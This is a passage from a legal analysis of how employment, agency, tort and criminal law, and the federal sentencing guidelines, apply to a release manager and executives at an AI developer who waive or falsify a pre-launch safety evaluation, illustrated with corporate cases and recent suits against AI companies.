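Employees below the officers also owe duties, but legal authorities disagree about whether these are fiduciary. *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace* (DeMott, 2015) compares two answers from the American Law Institute. The Institute's Restatement of Agency treats every employee as an agent who owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty. Its Restatement of Employment Law limits that duty to employees in positions of trust and confidence, while others may owe a weaker duty of loyalty implied by their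 contracts.

DeMott, who drafted the agency version, sees problems with both. If all employees are fiduciaries, a company can threaten a dismissed worker with a claim of disloyalty to discourage a justified lawsuit. If only trusted employees are, companies may write contracts that describe nearly everyone as trusted. She thinks the trusted group extends below the top executives. It should include a release manager who can waive a safety test and certify the result without a second signature.

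### Duties of an ordinary agent

Whether or not the release manager is a fiduciary, the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency lists more specific duties that fit an override better than loyalty does. A manager who waives a test to meet the company's launch date may be loyal and still breach several of them. The most directly relevant is section 8.09, which requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow all lawful instructions from the employer and the people it designates.

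| Section | Duty | How a waiver could breach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.07 | Keep to the terms of any contract with the employer | The manager's contract requires compliance with company safety policies |
| 8.08 | Use the care, competence and diligence normal for such work | The manager waives the test without checking what fault it would detect |
| 8.09 | Stay within authority and follow lawful instructions | Only the board may grant exceptions, and the manager grants one anyway |
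| 8.10 | Act reasonably and avoid conduct likely to damage the business | The manager boasts to customers about skipping tests |
| 8.11 | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the employer would want | The manager tells nobody about the waiver |

Section 8.08 sets a stricter standard for the release manager than Delaware law sets for the chief executive. An ordinary agent breaches it by being careless, whereas an officer is liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith. Laster acknowledges that Delaware requires more proof against corporate fiduciaries than other areas of civil law do. The usual justification is that executives have to take business risks. That justifies protecting a decision to launch an uncertain product, but it is a poor reason to hold an executive who sets an impossible deadline to a lower standard than the manager who has to meet it.

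In practice, this difference is much smaller, because companies seldom sue ordinary employees for carelessness and California law often makes the employer bear the cost.

### Unclear and conflicting orders

A manager accused of disobedience may argue that the order meant something else. Because authority rests on the manager's reasonable belief, this defense depends on the Restatement's test of reasonableness, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*. If the manager knows what the company meant, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the order means what a reasonable person in the same position would have understood it to mean.

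Under this test, calling the launch a preview does not help the release manager if they knew that the board meant "wider deployment" to include previews. A manager who joined later and read a written rule that didn't define the term would have a better defense. Managers also have authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the company's objectives. They could use that authority to fill a gap in the rule, but not to skip a test that the rule expressly requires.

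Permission to skip a test can also end without a new order. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the company would no longer agree. Suppose the release manager has standing permission to skip the second evaluation for minor updates. If the first evaluation unexpectedly finds that an update helps users build weapons, the manager can no longer rely on that permission. But an order withdrawing permission takes effect only once the employee has notice of it. If the board tightens its rule on Monday without telling the release team, it cannot fairly treat a waiver on Tuesday as disobedience.

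In variant C, the manager has two incompatible instructions. The manager's principal is the company. The chief executive gives orders on the company's behalf but cannot repeal the board's rule, so a manager who knows that the rule came from the board cannot reasonably treat the deadline as an exception to it. But many managers would not know where the rule came from. If both instructions arrived by email from the same vice president, the manager could reasonably assume that the later one replaced the earlier one.

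California's Labor Code excuses employees from following directions when obedience is impossible, and nobody could have obeyed both instructions here. The manager could still have reported the conflict, because the duty to pass on information does not depend on being able to meet the deadline. If the manager emailed the vice president before launch that there was no time for the second evaluation, that email would be the manager's best evidence of good faith and would put the vice president on notice.

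Directors can misremember how firm their own instructions were. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) reviewed the firing of Arthur Demoulas, chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. In August 2024, independent directors gave Demoulas a list of governance issues to address. They later recalled the items as requirements, while Demoulas and two directors allied with him recalled them as proposals for discussion. Laster found that the list set priorities, not specific mandates. The minutes were of limited help because Demoulas's personal lawyer generally drafted them to protect management.

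Laster upheld the firing anyway, because the directors had acted in good faith on rational concerns about Demoulas's resistance to oversight. A board can therefore dismiss an executive without proving that the executive disobeyed an order. If it wants damages for disobedience, it will need a clear record of what it ordered.

### Dismissal, lost pay and damages

Dismissing a release manager is even simpler. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that no law forbids. The developer would not need to show that the waiver was an override or that it caused the damage. The main legal risk is that a manager who had reported a safety problem may claim the dismissal was retaliation.

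The company can also reduce the manager's pay, as McDonald's did with Fairhurst. In November 2018, more than thirty employees saw him pull a colleague onto his lap at a staff party. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment, but the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, proposed an exception and the board's audit committee approved it. Fairhurst lost half of his target bonus for the year, signed a "last chance" letter and kept his job. The board dismissed him a year later, and he received no severance and no bonus for 2019. Because the committee approved the exception, it was not an override, but it presumably made the policy harder to enforce against anyone more junior.

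Managers at AI companies may have more to lose in shares than in bonuses. Companies often grant shares that employees earn over several years, and an employee who leaves early usually forfeits any shares not yet earned. California generally prevents employers from taking back wages that employees have earned, so an AI company that wants to cut bonuses over safety violations has to write that condition into its bonus plan beforehand. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover some bonuses, but only from executive officers and only after the company corrects its accounts.

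The company can also sue for damages. McDonald's dismissed Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee. According to Goodwin (2023), the company learned in July 2020 that he had lied to its investigators about relationships with several other employees. It sued him that August for breach of fiduciary duty and for obtaining his exit terms by fraud. In December 2021, he agreed to return $105 million in cash and shares.

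### Why employers rarely sue

Easterbrook could return $105 million because McDonald's had paid him so much, but few release managers could pay even a small part of a $40 million loss. Suing the manager could also weaken the developer's defense. To recover for negligence, the developer would have to prove that the manager was negligent, which is what the damaged business needs to prove against the developer. The developer could wait until it had settled with the business, but a new suit would then bring back the publicity, and the manager's lawyers would ask for every email about deadlines and earlier waivers.

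The people who decide whether the company sues may also share the blame. McDonald's sued Easterbrook after he deceived its board, and Teligent's executives faced a suit in the company's name only after an outside administrator took over. In variant C, the chief executive who set the deadline would have strong reason to avoid a trial about it. Even leaders who did nothing wrong might worry that suing one manager would teach others to hide their mistakes.

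California law removes much of what the developer could gain. Section 2802 of the Labor Code requires employers to cover an employee's necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing the job or obeying the employer's directions. If the damaged business sued the release manager personally, the developer might have to pay for the manager's lawyers and any judgment. The manager cannot waive this right. Courts generally ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. This is the same broad test that makes a California employer liable for a disobedient employee, so it tends to protect the employee too.

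The protection covers losses from obeying an unlawful direction unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. If the manager in variant C suspects that skipping the second evaluation breaks the law but is not sure, the manager could still claim protection for obeying the deadline. An employee who never thought about the law is also protected, but a manager who became convinced that the order was illegal and obeyed it anyway would not be. The rule sensibly encourages people to refuse orders they know are illegal, but it also gives a nervous manager a reason not to ask the legal department.

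A California appeals court held in 2011 that section 2802 also does not cover an employee's costs of fighting the employer's own lawsuit. Employers can still bring some such lawsuits, because another section of the Labor Code makes employees liable to their employer for "culpable" negligence. The manager's lawyers would reply that an ordinary mistake is a cost of doing business, which section 2802 leaves with the employer.

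### The release manager and the vice president

In variant A, the release manager breached the duties to follow instructions, stay within authority and pass on information. The manager would also find it very hard to argue that the board's rule was unclear, since someone who thought the waiver was allowed would have had no reason to hide it by marking the second evaluation as complete. The developer would have good grounds to dismiss the manager and could sue for damages. The manager's claim to protection under section 2802 would be weak, because falsifying a record is hard to describe as a necessary part of the job.

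The manager is in a better position in variant B because the manager told the vice president before launch. If the vice president could approve exceptions, or the manager reasonably believed so, the vice president's silence might count as consent, especially if the vice president had been similarly silent before earlier launches. This argument fails if the manager knew that only the board could approve an exception.

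The vice president's legal position depends on rank. A vice president who was an officer responsible for releases had to act on a red flag or report it. But the board's rule is only company policy, and a plaintiff would have to show evidence of misconduct and a failure "sufficiently sustained, systematic, or striking" to amount to bad faith. Forgetting to forward one message would not meet that standard, but deliberately keeping quiet to save the launch date might, particularly if the law required the evaluation.

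If the vice president is not an officer, the company needs to prove much less. The vice president knew something the board would plainly have wanted to know and made no reasonable effort to pass it on, which breaches an ordinary agent's duty whether the vice president was disloyal or just too busy. An officer could face the same claim, because officers are agents too, but would argue that Delaware's bad-faith requirement applies. In Teligent, McCormick rejected an attempt to avoid that requirement by presenting an oversight claim as one about carelessness.

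## When can a manager or executive be sued or prosecuted personally?

Even if a company decides not to sue a manager who waived a safety test, an injured outsider can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. In a civil suit, a person's liability depends mainly on whether they took part in the wrong. Criminal liability is narrower. After safety failures, American prosecutors have charged everyone from mine superintendents to chief executives, mostly for lying about safety and less often for the unsafe decision itself.

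### Taking part in the wrong

An employee who commits a tort is personally liable for it, even if the employer is liable too. Section 7.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency makes no exception for employees who act with authority. A release manager who carelessly waives a test is therefore still liable even if a vice president approved the waiver. A business harmed by the release can sue the manager and the AI firm together.

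Outsiders can sue a manager under section 7.02 only if the manager breached a duty owed to them, so disobedience alone does not make the manager liable to them. A manager who breaks the board's rule for a sound technical reason may owe the damaged business nothing. Obedience does not necessarily protect the manager either, since one who carelessly follows an order to skip the test may owe the business $40 million.

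Executives rarely waive tests themselves, and holding office does not make them liable for what their staff do. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court let a condominium resident sue the directors of her owners' association personally. She had installed outdoor lights after a burglary, the board ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder then attacked her in her home. The court held that directors can be liable if they authorize, direct or take part in a tort, or if they know or should know of a danger under their control and carelessly fail to act. The plaintiff must also show that a prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

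Under this test, an executive who stays silent can be liable, but only for dangers within their control. California courts are also more willing to hold individuals liable for physical injuries than for financial losses. In 1970, the same court refused to make the president of an insurance agency pay for an insurer's losses on a policy he had carelessly underpriced.

### Founders and chief executives as defendants

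Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both had been engineers at Google, where they developed a chatbot model called LaMDA. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Garcia alleged that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the two men left to start their own company to bypass Google's safety protocols.

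Even if that is true, resigning to escape a safety rule is not an override, because Google's internal rules no longer bound the founders once they left. Someone who resigns for this reason can still be personally liable to outsiders.

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave it none. She relied instead on the alter-ego exception, which applies when shareholders dominate a company so completely, and misuse it so badly, that a court may disregard its separate existence. She alleged, among other things, that the founders had personally coded and designed much of the system. The court found that her allegations "conceivably could support" the alter-ego theory. In May 2025, it denied the founders' motions to dismiss but let them refile after 90 days, so that Garcia could first gather evidence about jurisdiction.

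The order left open whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, although Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, described them as subject to it because of their personal involvement in the product. Shazeer had renewed his motion by September 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's (2025) written testimony to a Senate committee. The court does not seem to have ruled on it before the parties settled. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing of January 7, 2026 shows the settlement included both founders. The parties did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether either founder paid anything.

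Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by suing executives where they live. Many of the suits against Sam Altman are in California, his home state. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits over harm from ChatGPT, with Altman among the defendants. It also paused challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to run the combined case. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits by September.

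At least two of the California complaints also target people below Altman. Edelson's *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm filed for the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, names "John Doe Employees 1-10" as defendants. So does Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) for another ChatGPT user, Scott Winters. The Raine family's lawyers describe these unnamed people as executives, managers and engineers who took part in or authorized a decision to cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. California lets plaintiffs replace such placeholders with real names once they learn them, for example from a company's internal emails, so a release manager could become a defendant long after the suit begins.

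On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features went into production. It also alleges more generally that he controlled, approved and ratified the harmful conduct. The specific allegations matter more because the participation rule requires more than general control of a company, which nearly any chief executive has.

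The plaintiffs in these complaints attribute the decision to Altman, whereas xAI blamed a lone employee who evaded review. Plaintiffs have good reason to attribute a decision to the most senior person they can. Altman's personal involvement would make him liable and could support punitive damages against OpenAI. It may not change who pays the compensation, since companies usually cover their executives' legal costs and insure them.

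In September, a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas also sued both in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14. Iowa's suit has a separate count on the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so a court there may examine decisions about how staff ran tests.

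As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Altman is personally liable for anything ChatGPT did. The rulings so far mostly concern which court should hear a case. Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter much less in the long term. For now, plaintiffs are naming more individuals as defendants, but such claims can end without a ruling on a founder's personal wrongdoing, as the Character.AI settlement shows.

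### Conviction without knowledge

Prosecutors usually have to prove a defendant's knowledge or intent. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes that requirement for a small group of offenses. It began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a company in Buffalo, New York, that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs under its own label. The company had shipped misbranded or adulterated drugs, which was a crime under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act even if nobody knew of the fault. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

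The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. It reasoned that people with "a responsible share" in an illegal shipment are better able to protect the public than customers are, and so should bear the risk. The majority declined to say which employees have such a share, and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the rule to the head of a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had trusted capable subordinates to deal with the problem. But the FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that his system worked. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine. It held that prosecutors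 need only show that an executive's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that they failed to do so. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

The penalties can include prison. Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Officials estimated that about 56,000 people may have fallen ill. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanors but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the federal appeals court for several midwestern states upheld the sentences by two votes to one. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge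 thought it unconstitutional to imprison them without proof of a guilty mind.

This disagreement is the main objection to the doctrine. The doctrine's defenders reply that it punishes executives for failing to use their power, not for an employee's act. This reply is persuasive for Park, who had a warning, but less so for an executive whose staff hid a problem well. The defense of powerlessness helps such an executive only if no reasonable system would have revealed the problem.

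Middle managers can be "responsible corporate officers" too. Four managers at Synthes, a medical device company, pleaded guilty to misdemeanors after the company tested a bone cement on patients without FDA authorization. In 2011, a judge sent all four to prison, including a director of regulatory and clinical affairs, who got five months.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is well established for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly include "any responsible corporate officer" among the people prosecutors can charge, though many offenses under those acts require negligence or knowledge. California courts have applied a civil version of the doctrine to executives whose companies broke environmental rules.

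No frontier AI law yet seems to trigger the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which makes responsible individuals liable for an existing offense that requires no guilty knowledge. California's SB 53 and New York's equivalent instead impose civil penalties on large developers. The civil version of the doctrine does not fit SB 53 easily either, because the law's penalties apply to a "large frontier developer", a category defined partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. However, an AI system that diagnoses disease can be a medical device, so a manager who releases one without the required FDA clearance could be prosecuted under the same act as Park.

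A new criminal statute could change this. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal targets companies, but if legislators created an offense that required no knowledge, prosecutors could ask the courts to extend it to the people in charge. Uthmeier had already widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

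### What prosecutors have charged people with

Where the doctrine does not apply, prosecutors must charge an ordinary offense. The table covers people from six well-known safety or compliance failures. All the cases were criminal except the civil suit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against Timothy Brown.

| Person | Position | Main allegation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
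| Mark Forkner, Boeing | Chief technical pilot, 737 MAX | Fraud: misleading regulators about flight software | Acquittal, 2022 |
| Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen | General manager of a US environmental office | Conspiracy to hide emissions cheating, and a Clean Air Act offense | Guilty plea; seven years in prison, 2017 |
| Gary May, Massey Energy | Superintendent at the Upper Big Branch mine | Conspiracy to obstruct mine inspectors | Guilty plea; 21 months in prison, 2013 |
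| Hughie Stover, Massey Energy | Security chief at the same mine | False statements and obstruction | Conviction; three years in prison, 2012 |
| Don Blankenship, Massey Energy | Chief executive | Conspiracy to break mine safety rules; lying to investors and the SEC | Conviction for the safety conspiracy only; one year in prison, 2016 |
| Robert Kaluza, BP | Well-site leader, Deepwater Horizon | Manslaughter and negligent pollution | Manslaughter counts dropped or dismissed; acquittal on pollution, 2016 |
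| Donald Vidrine, BP | Well-site leader, Deepwater Horizon | The same | Manslaughter counts dropped or dismissed; guilty plea on pollution and ten months' probation, 2016 |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Chief security officer | Obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony | Conviction; three years' probation, 2023 |
| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Vice president in charge of security | Misleading investors about security | SEC dropped the case, 2025 |

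Six of the nine people were accused mainly of deception. Only the BP supervisors were charged solely over an unsafe decision, while Blankenship faced both kinds of allegation.

Sullivan's case shows the difference. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Prosecutors charged him with hiding the breach from the commission, not with having weak security, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2025.

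The SEC's claims against Brown likewise depended on what SolarWinds had told the public. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of them but let the SEC pursue claims that a statement on the company's website exaggerated its security practices. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

Prosecutors have practical reasons to concentrate on lies. Federal statutes on fraud, false statements and obstruction apply in every industry, whereas an unsafe decision is usually a crime only if a statute sets a safety standard for that activity. A lie is also useful evidence of what someone knew. If a manager certifies a test that never took place, jurors can infer that the manager understood why the test mattered.

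Managers are hard to prosecute for unsafe decisions, even after many deaths. Kaluza and Vidrine were BP's most senior supervisors aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig when it exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Prosecutors argued that the two men had accepted a poor explanation for abnormal pressure readings and carried on without phoning engineers onshore. The courts dismissed one set of manslaughter counts because the statute covered people who operate a vessel, not those who supervise drilling. Prosecutors later dropped the other manslaughter counts, which required gross negligence. BP had already pleaded guilty to 11 felony counts over the deaths, based on the two supervisors' negligence.

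Blankenship is the main exception to the pattern. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of violations while pressing managers for more coal. The jury convicted him of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards, a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison, but acquitted him of the felony charges about lying to investors and the SEC. Prosecutors could bring the conspiracy charge because federal law sets detailed safety standards for mines and makes willful violations a crime. The law also lets them charge any director, officer or agent who knowingly authorized, ordered or carried out a company's violation, so a mine superintendent and a chief executive can both be prosecuted for the same violation. No comparable federal statute covers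 the testing of AI models.

### Does the blame fall on the middle?

A common complaint is that companies and prosecutors sacrifice middle managers to protect those above them. Forkner's case partly supports this. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived regulators, and the department said the misconduct was not "facilitated by senior management". Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to the software. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

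The Volkswagen case supports the complaint more strongly. Before his sentencing, Schmidt wrote to the judge that he had followed a script his superiors had approved when he met a California regulator. The judge still sentenced him to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he remained in Germany, which does not generally extradite its citizens to the United States.

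The other cases fit less well. Sullivan was a senior executive, and so was Stewart Parnell, the head of Peanut Corporation of America, whose salmonella-contaminated products killed nine people. The company had sent customers certificates of clean test results for products that had failed tests or never been tested. Parnell was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015, far longer than the sentences his managers received. At Massey, prosecutors moved up the hierarchy. David Hughart, who ran another group of the company's mines, told a court when he pleaded guilty that the chief executive, Blankenship, had taken part in warning mines about inspections. Prosecutors indicted Blankenship the next year.

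Punishment at Massey was nevertheless heavier below the top. Hughart was sentenced to 42 months in prison, May to 21 months and Blankenship to 12 months. The difference came largely from the offenses. Hughart and May admitted to felonies involving the obstruction of inspectors, while the jury convicted Blankenship only of a misdemeanor. Executives can create pressure to lie without lying themselves. The managers below them are more likely to sign the records, send the emails and meet the regulators, so they leave more evidence of the lies that carry long sentences.

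These famous cases suggest that middle managers are easier to charge than their superiors, but that juries will not always convict them when responsibility seems to lie elsewhere. The cases are not a representative sample, however, and prosecutors may have quietly declined to charge many other people at every rank.

### Personal liability for the waived evaluation

In variant A, the damaged business can sue the release manager personally if waiving the test was careless, because the manager took part in the tort. The vice president and the chief executive did not take part, so they are not liable unless they should have known of the danger.

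The false record that hid the waiver matters more in criminal law. If it stays inside the company and deceives nobody outside, prosecutors may have no offense to charge. If the manager sends it to a federal agency, the manager could face up to five years in prison for making a false statement. Forkner could argue that he had not known the truth about the software, but the release manager could not claim ignorance of the skipped test after deciding to skip it.

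In variant B, a vice president who knew of the waiver, could stop the release and carelessly did nothing may be personally liable under the *Frances T.* test, if a court applies it to an executive of that rank. Silence alone is rarely a crime. Even concealing a felony, which the jury convicted Sullivan of, requires an underlying felony and an active step to hide it, and waiving an internal test is not a felony. The vice president's criminal risk would therefore come mostly from actions after the damage, such as telling investigators that the evaluation had gone well.

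In variant C, the damaged business would argue that the chief executive directed the tort by setting a deadline that left no time for the test. The chief executive could reply that a tight deadline is not an order to skip the test, and that the manager should have asked for more time. An email warning that the two instructions conflicted would badly weaken that argument. The manager would remain liable for any carelessness of their own.

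Blankenship's conviction shows that a chief executive who presses for output while knowing of violations can be criminally liable. Prosecutors could not readily use the same approach here, because only a company rule requires the second evaluation. If the chief executive then assured investors or a regulator that every model had passed both evaluations, prosecutors would have a much more familiar case.

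## When does a compliance program protect a company from its own manager's violation?

A compliance program is rarely a defense to a federal charge, as the Ionia tanker case showed. It helps mainly when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and when a judge sets the fine. How much it helps depends partly on the rank of the employee who broke the law.

### What counts as an effective program

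The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, defines an effective compliance program in section 8B2.1 of *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). To have one, a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and respect for the law. The section lists seven minimum requirements, which the table applies to the developer in the invented case.

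| Requirement | A possible version at the invented developer |
| --- | --- |
| Standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime | A written rule on who may certify test results to customers and agencies |
| Board oversight, a senior executive with overall responsibility, and a day-to-day head with enough resources and direct access to the board | The head of compliance can reach the board's safety committee without going through the chief executive |
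| Reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority | The developer does not promote someone who falsified an earlier release record |
| Training suited to each person's role | Release managers learn that a false test certificate can be fraud |
| Auditing, regular evaluation of the program, and a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation | Auditors compare release records with the test logs |
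| Consistent incentives and discipline | Bonuses do not depend only on launch dates |
| A reasonable response to any crime the company detects | The developer finds out how one person could certify a test alone, and changes that |

A company must also periodically assess which crimes its business makes likely. In one of the Commission's examples, a company whose salespeople have some freedom in describing a product needs procedures to prevent fraud. An AI developer faces a similar risk if its staff tell customers how a model performed in safety tests.

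A program can still be effective if it fails to prevent a particular crime, although a second, similar crime casts doubt on it. Ignoring applicable industry practice also counts against a company. If most frontier developers came to require two signatures on a release record, a developer that accepted only one would have more trouble defending its program.

### How the manager's rank affects the credit

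A judge who finds that a company had an effective compliance program subtracts 3 points from its culpability score, which measures how much the company is to blame and helps determine the fine. Under section 8C2.5(f), however, the company can lose this credit depending on who "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of" the crime. A person condones a crime if they know of it and don't take reasonable steps to stop it. A person is willfully ignorant if they fail to investigate when the circumstances would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

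The company normally gets no credit for its compliance program if any of its high-level personnel, including directors, executive officers and the heads of major business units, was involved in the crime. The same is true if the person involved controlled or helped set policy for the unit where the crime took place and that unit had at least 200 employees, or if the person was responsible for the compliance program.

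If the person had substantial authority but was not high-level, the judge presumes the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. This category includes many middle managers, as well as people outside management who can approve significant contracts. A release manager who decides whether a model is ready to launch has comparable discretion. California's punitive damages law would probably not treat the same person as a managing agent, so the manager's rank can count against a company in criminal sentencing but not in a civil suit over the same conduct.

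A company can escape both the bar and the presumption by meeting four conditions:

- The people who run the compliance program have express authority to go directly to the board or one of its committees.
- The program detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to.
- The company promptly reported the crime to the authorities.
- Nobody who runs the program was involved.

In variant A, the developer would probably have to rebut the presumption, because no one above the release manager learned of the false record until after the damage. It could argue that the manager evaded controls that usually work. But the manager could waive a test and certify it as complete without anyone checking, which suggests the controls were weak.

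### The fine in the invented case

Waiving the second evaluation is still not a federal crime, so the calculation needs another assumption. Suppose the damaged business was a customer, the manager emailed it the false release record to secure the sale, and a jury convicted the developer of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication).

The judge begins with a base fine, which is usually the greatest of three amounts: a figure from a table that reflects the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Money saved by skipping a required product test can count as gain. In the earlier example, the developer saved $500,000 by avoiding a delay, and the customer lost $40 million. If the judge finds that the manager was at least reckless about that loss, the base fine can be $40 million.

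The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the amounts in the offense table to account for inflation, for crimes committed on or after November 1, 2026. That change doesn't matter here because the base fine comes from the loss.

The culpability score starts at 5, and each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. At 5, the multipliers are 1.00 and 2.00, so the recommended fine is between $40 million and $80 million. An effective program reduces the score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.80, so the recommended fine is between $16 million and $32 million.

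That calculation applies to a crime by a junior employee. In a company with at least 50 employees, the involvement of someone with substantial authority adds 2 points. If the company has at least 1,000 employees, the involvement of a high-level person adds 4 points instead. The table assumes the developer has 3,000 employees. "Early report" means the company came forward promptly, before an investigation or exposure was imminent, then cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, which subtracts 5 points.

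| Most senior person involved in the fraud | Program credit | Early report | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior employee | No | No | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $40–80 million |
| Junior employee | Yes | No | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $16–32 million |
| Junior employee | No | Yes | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $2–8 million |
| Release manager | No | No | 7 | 1.40–2.80 | $56–112 million |
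| Release manager | Yes | No | 4 | 0.80–1.60 | $32–64 million |
| Release manager | No | Yes | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $16–32 million |
| Release manager | Yes | Yes | −1 | 0.05–0.20 | $2–8 million |
| Chief executive | No | No | 9 | 1.80–3.60 | $72–144 million |
| Chief executive | No | Yes | 4 | 0.80–1.60 | $32–64 million |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.20–0.40 | $8–16 million |

A federal statute generally caps the fine on a single count at twice the gain or loss, or $80 million here. A judge could exceed that only if the jury convicted the developer on several counts. The guidelines are advisory, so a judge can depart from the range. The developer would normally have to compensate the customer as well.

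An early report reduces a company's penalty more than an effective compliance program does, but the program can help the company find the crime in time to report it. In variant A, an audit that exposed the false record soon after the sale could save the developer tens of millions of dollars. A company that cooperates but does not report early gets 2 points off, and one that only accepts responsibility gets 1.

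In variant B, suppose the vice president knew of the waiver and then saw a release record showing both evaluations as complete. Letting the record go to the customer would condone the fraud. If the vice president ran a unit of at least 200 people, the developer would then normally lose its program credit, and its culpability score would rise by at least 3 points. Knowing only about the waiver would not condone the fraud, because the crime is the lie to the customer.

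The same distinction applies to the chief executive in variant C. An impossible deadline does not by itself make the chief executive part of a fraud. But prosecutors could argue willful ignorance if the chief executive knew there was no time for the second evaluation and asked no questions when the record showed it as complete.

The developer could also receive the 4 points if people with substantial authority tolerated the crime throughout the company, even if no top executive knew about it. Several release managers who routinely sent customers false records might be enough. At a company with at least 5,000 employees, such tolerance or a high-level person's involvement adds 5 points instead of 4.

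Judges rarely give companies credit at sentencing for having a compliance program. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal year 1992 through 2021 received it. Nearly 90 percent had no program. These figures suggest that a company should not expect much help from its program once a judge is sentencing it. A good program may still help earlier, by preventing crimes or by helping the company persuade prosecutors not to charge it.

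The formula applies only in some cases. It does not cover environmental crimes, for example. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced 110 organizations and applied the fine guidelines in about a third of the cases, according to U.S. Sentencing Commission data.

### What prosecutors ask about managers

Most of a program's value therefore depends on prosecutors, who can decide not to charge the company. The Justice Department's Criminal Division gives them *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* as guidance. Foley & Lardner's *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024) shows that prosecutors assess the program as it stood both at the time of the crime and at the time of the charging decision, so a company can still benefit from improving its program after a crime. The assessment can affect whether they charge the company, what penalty they seek and whether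 they demand an outside monitor.

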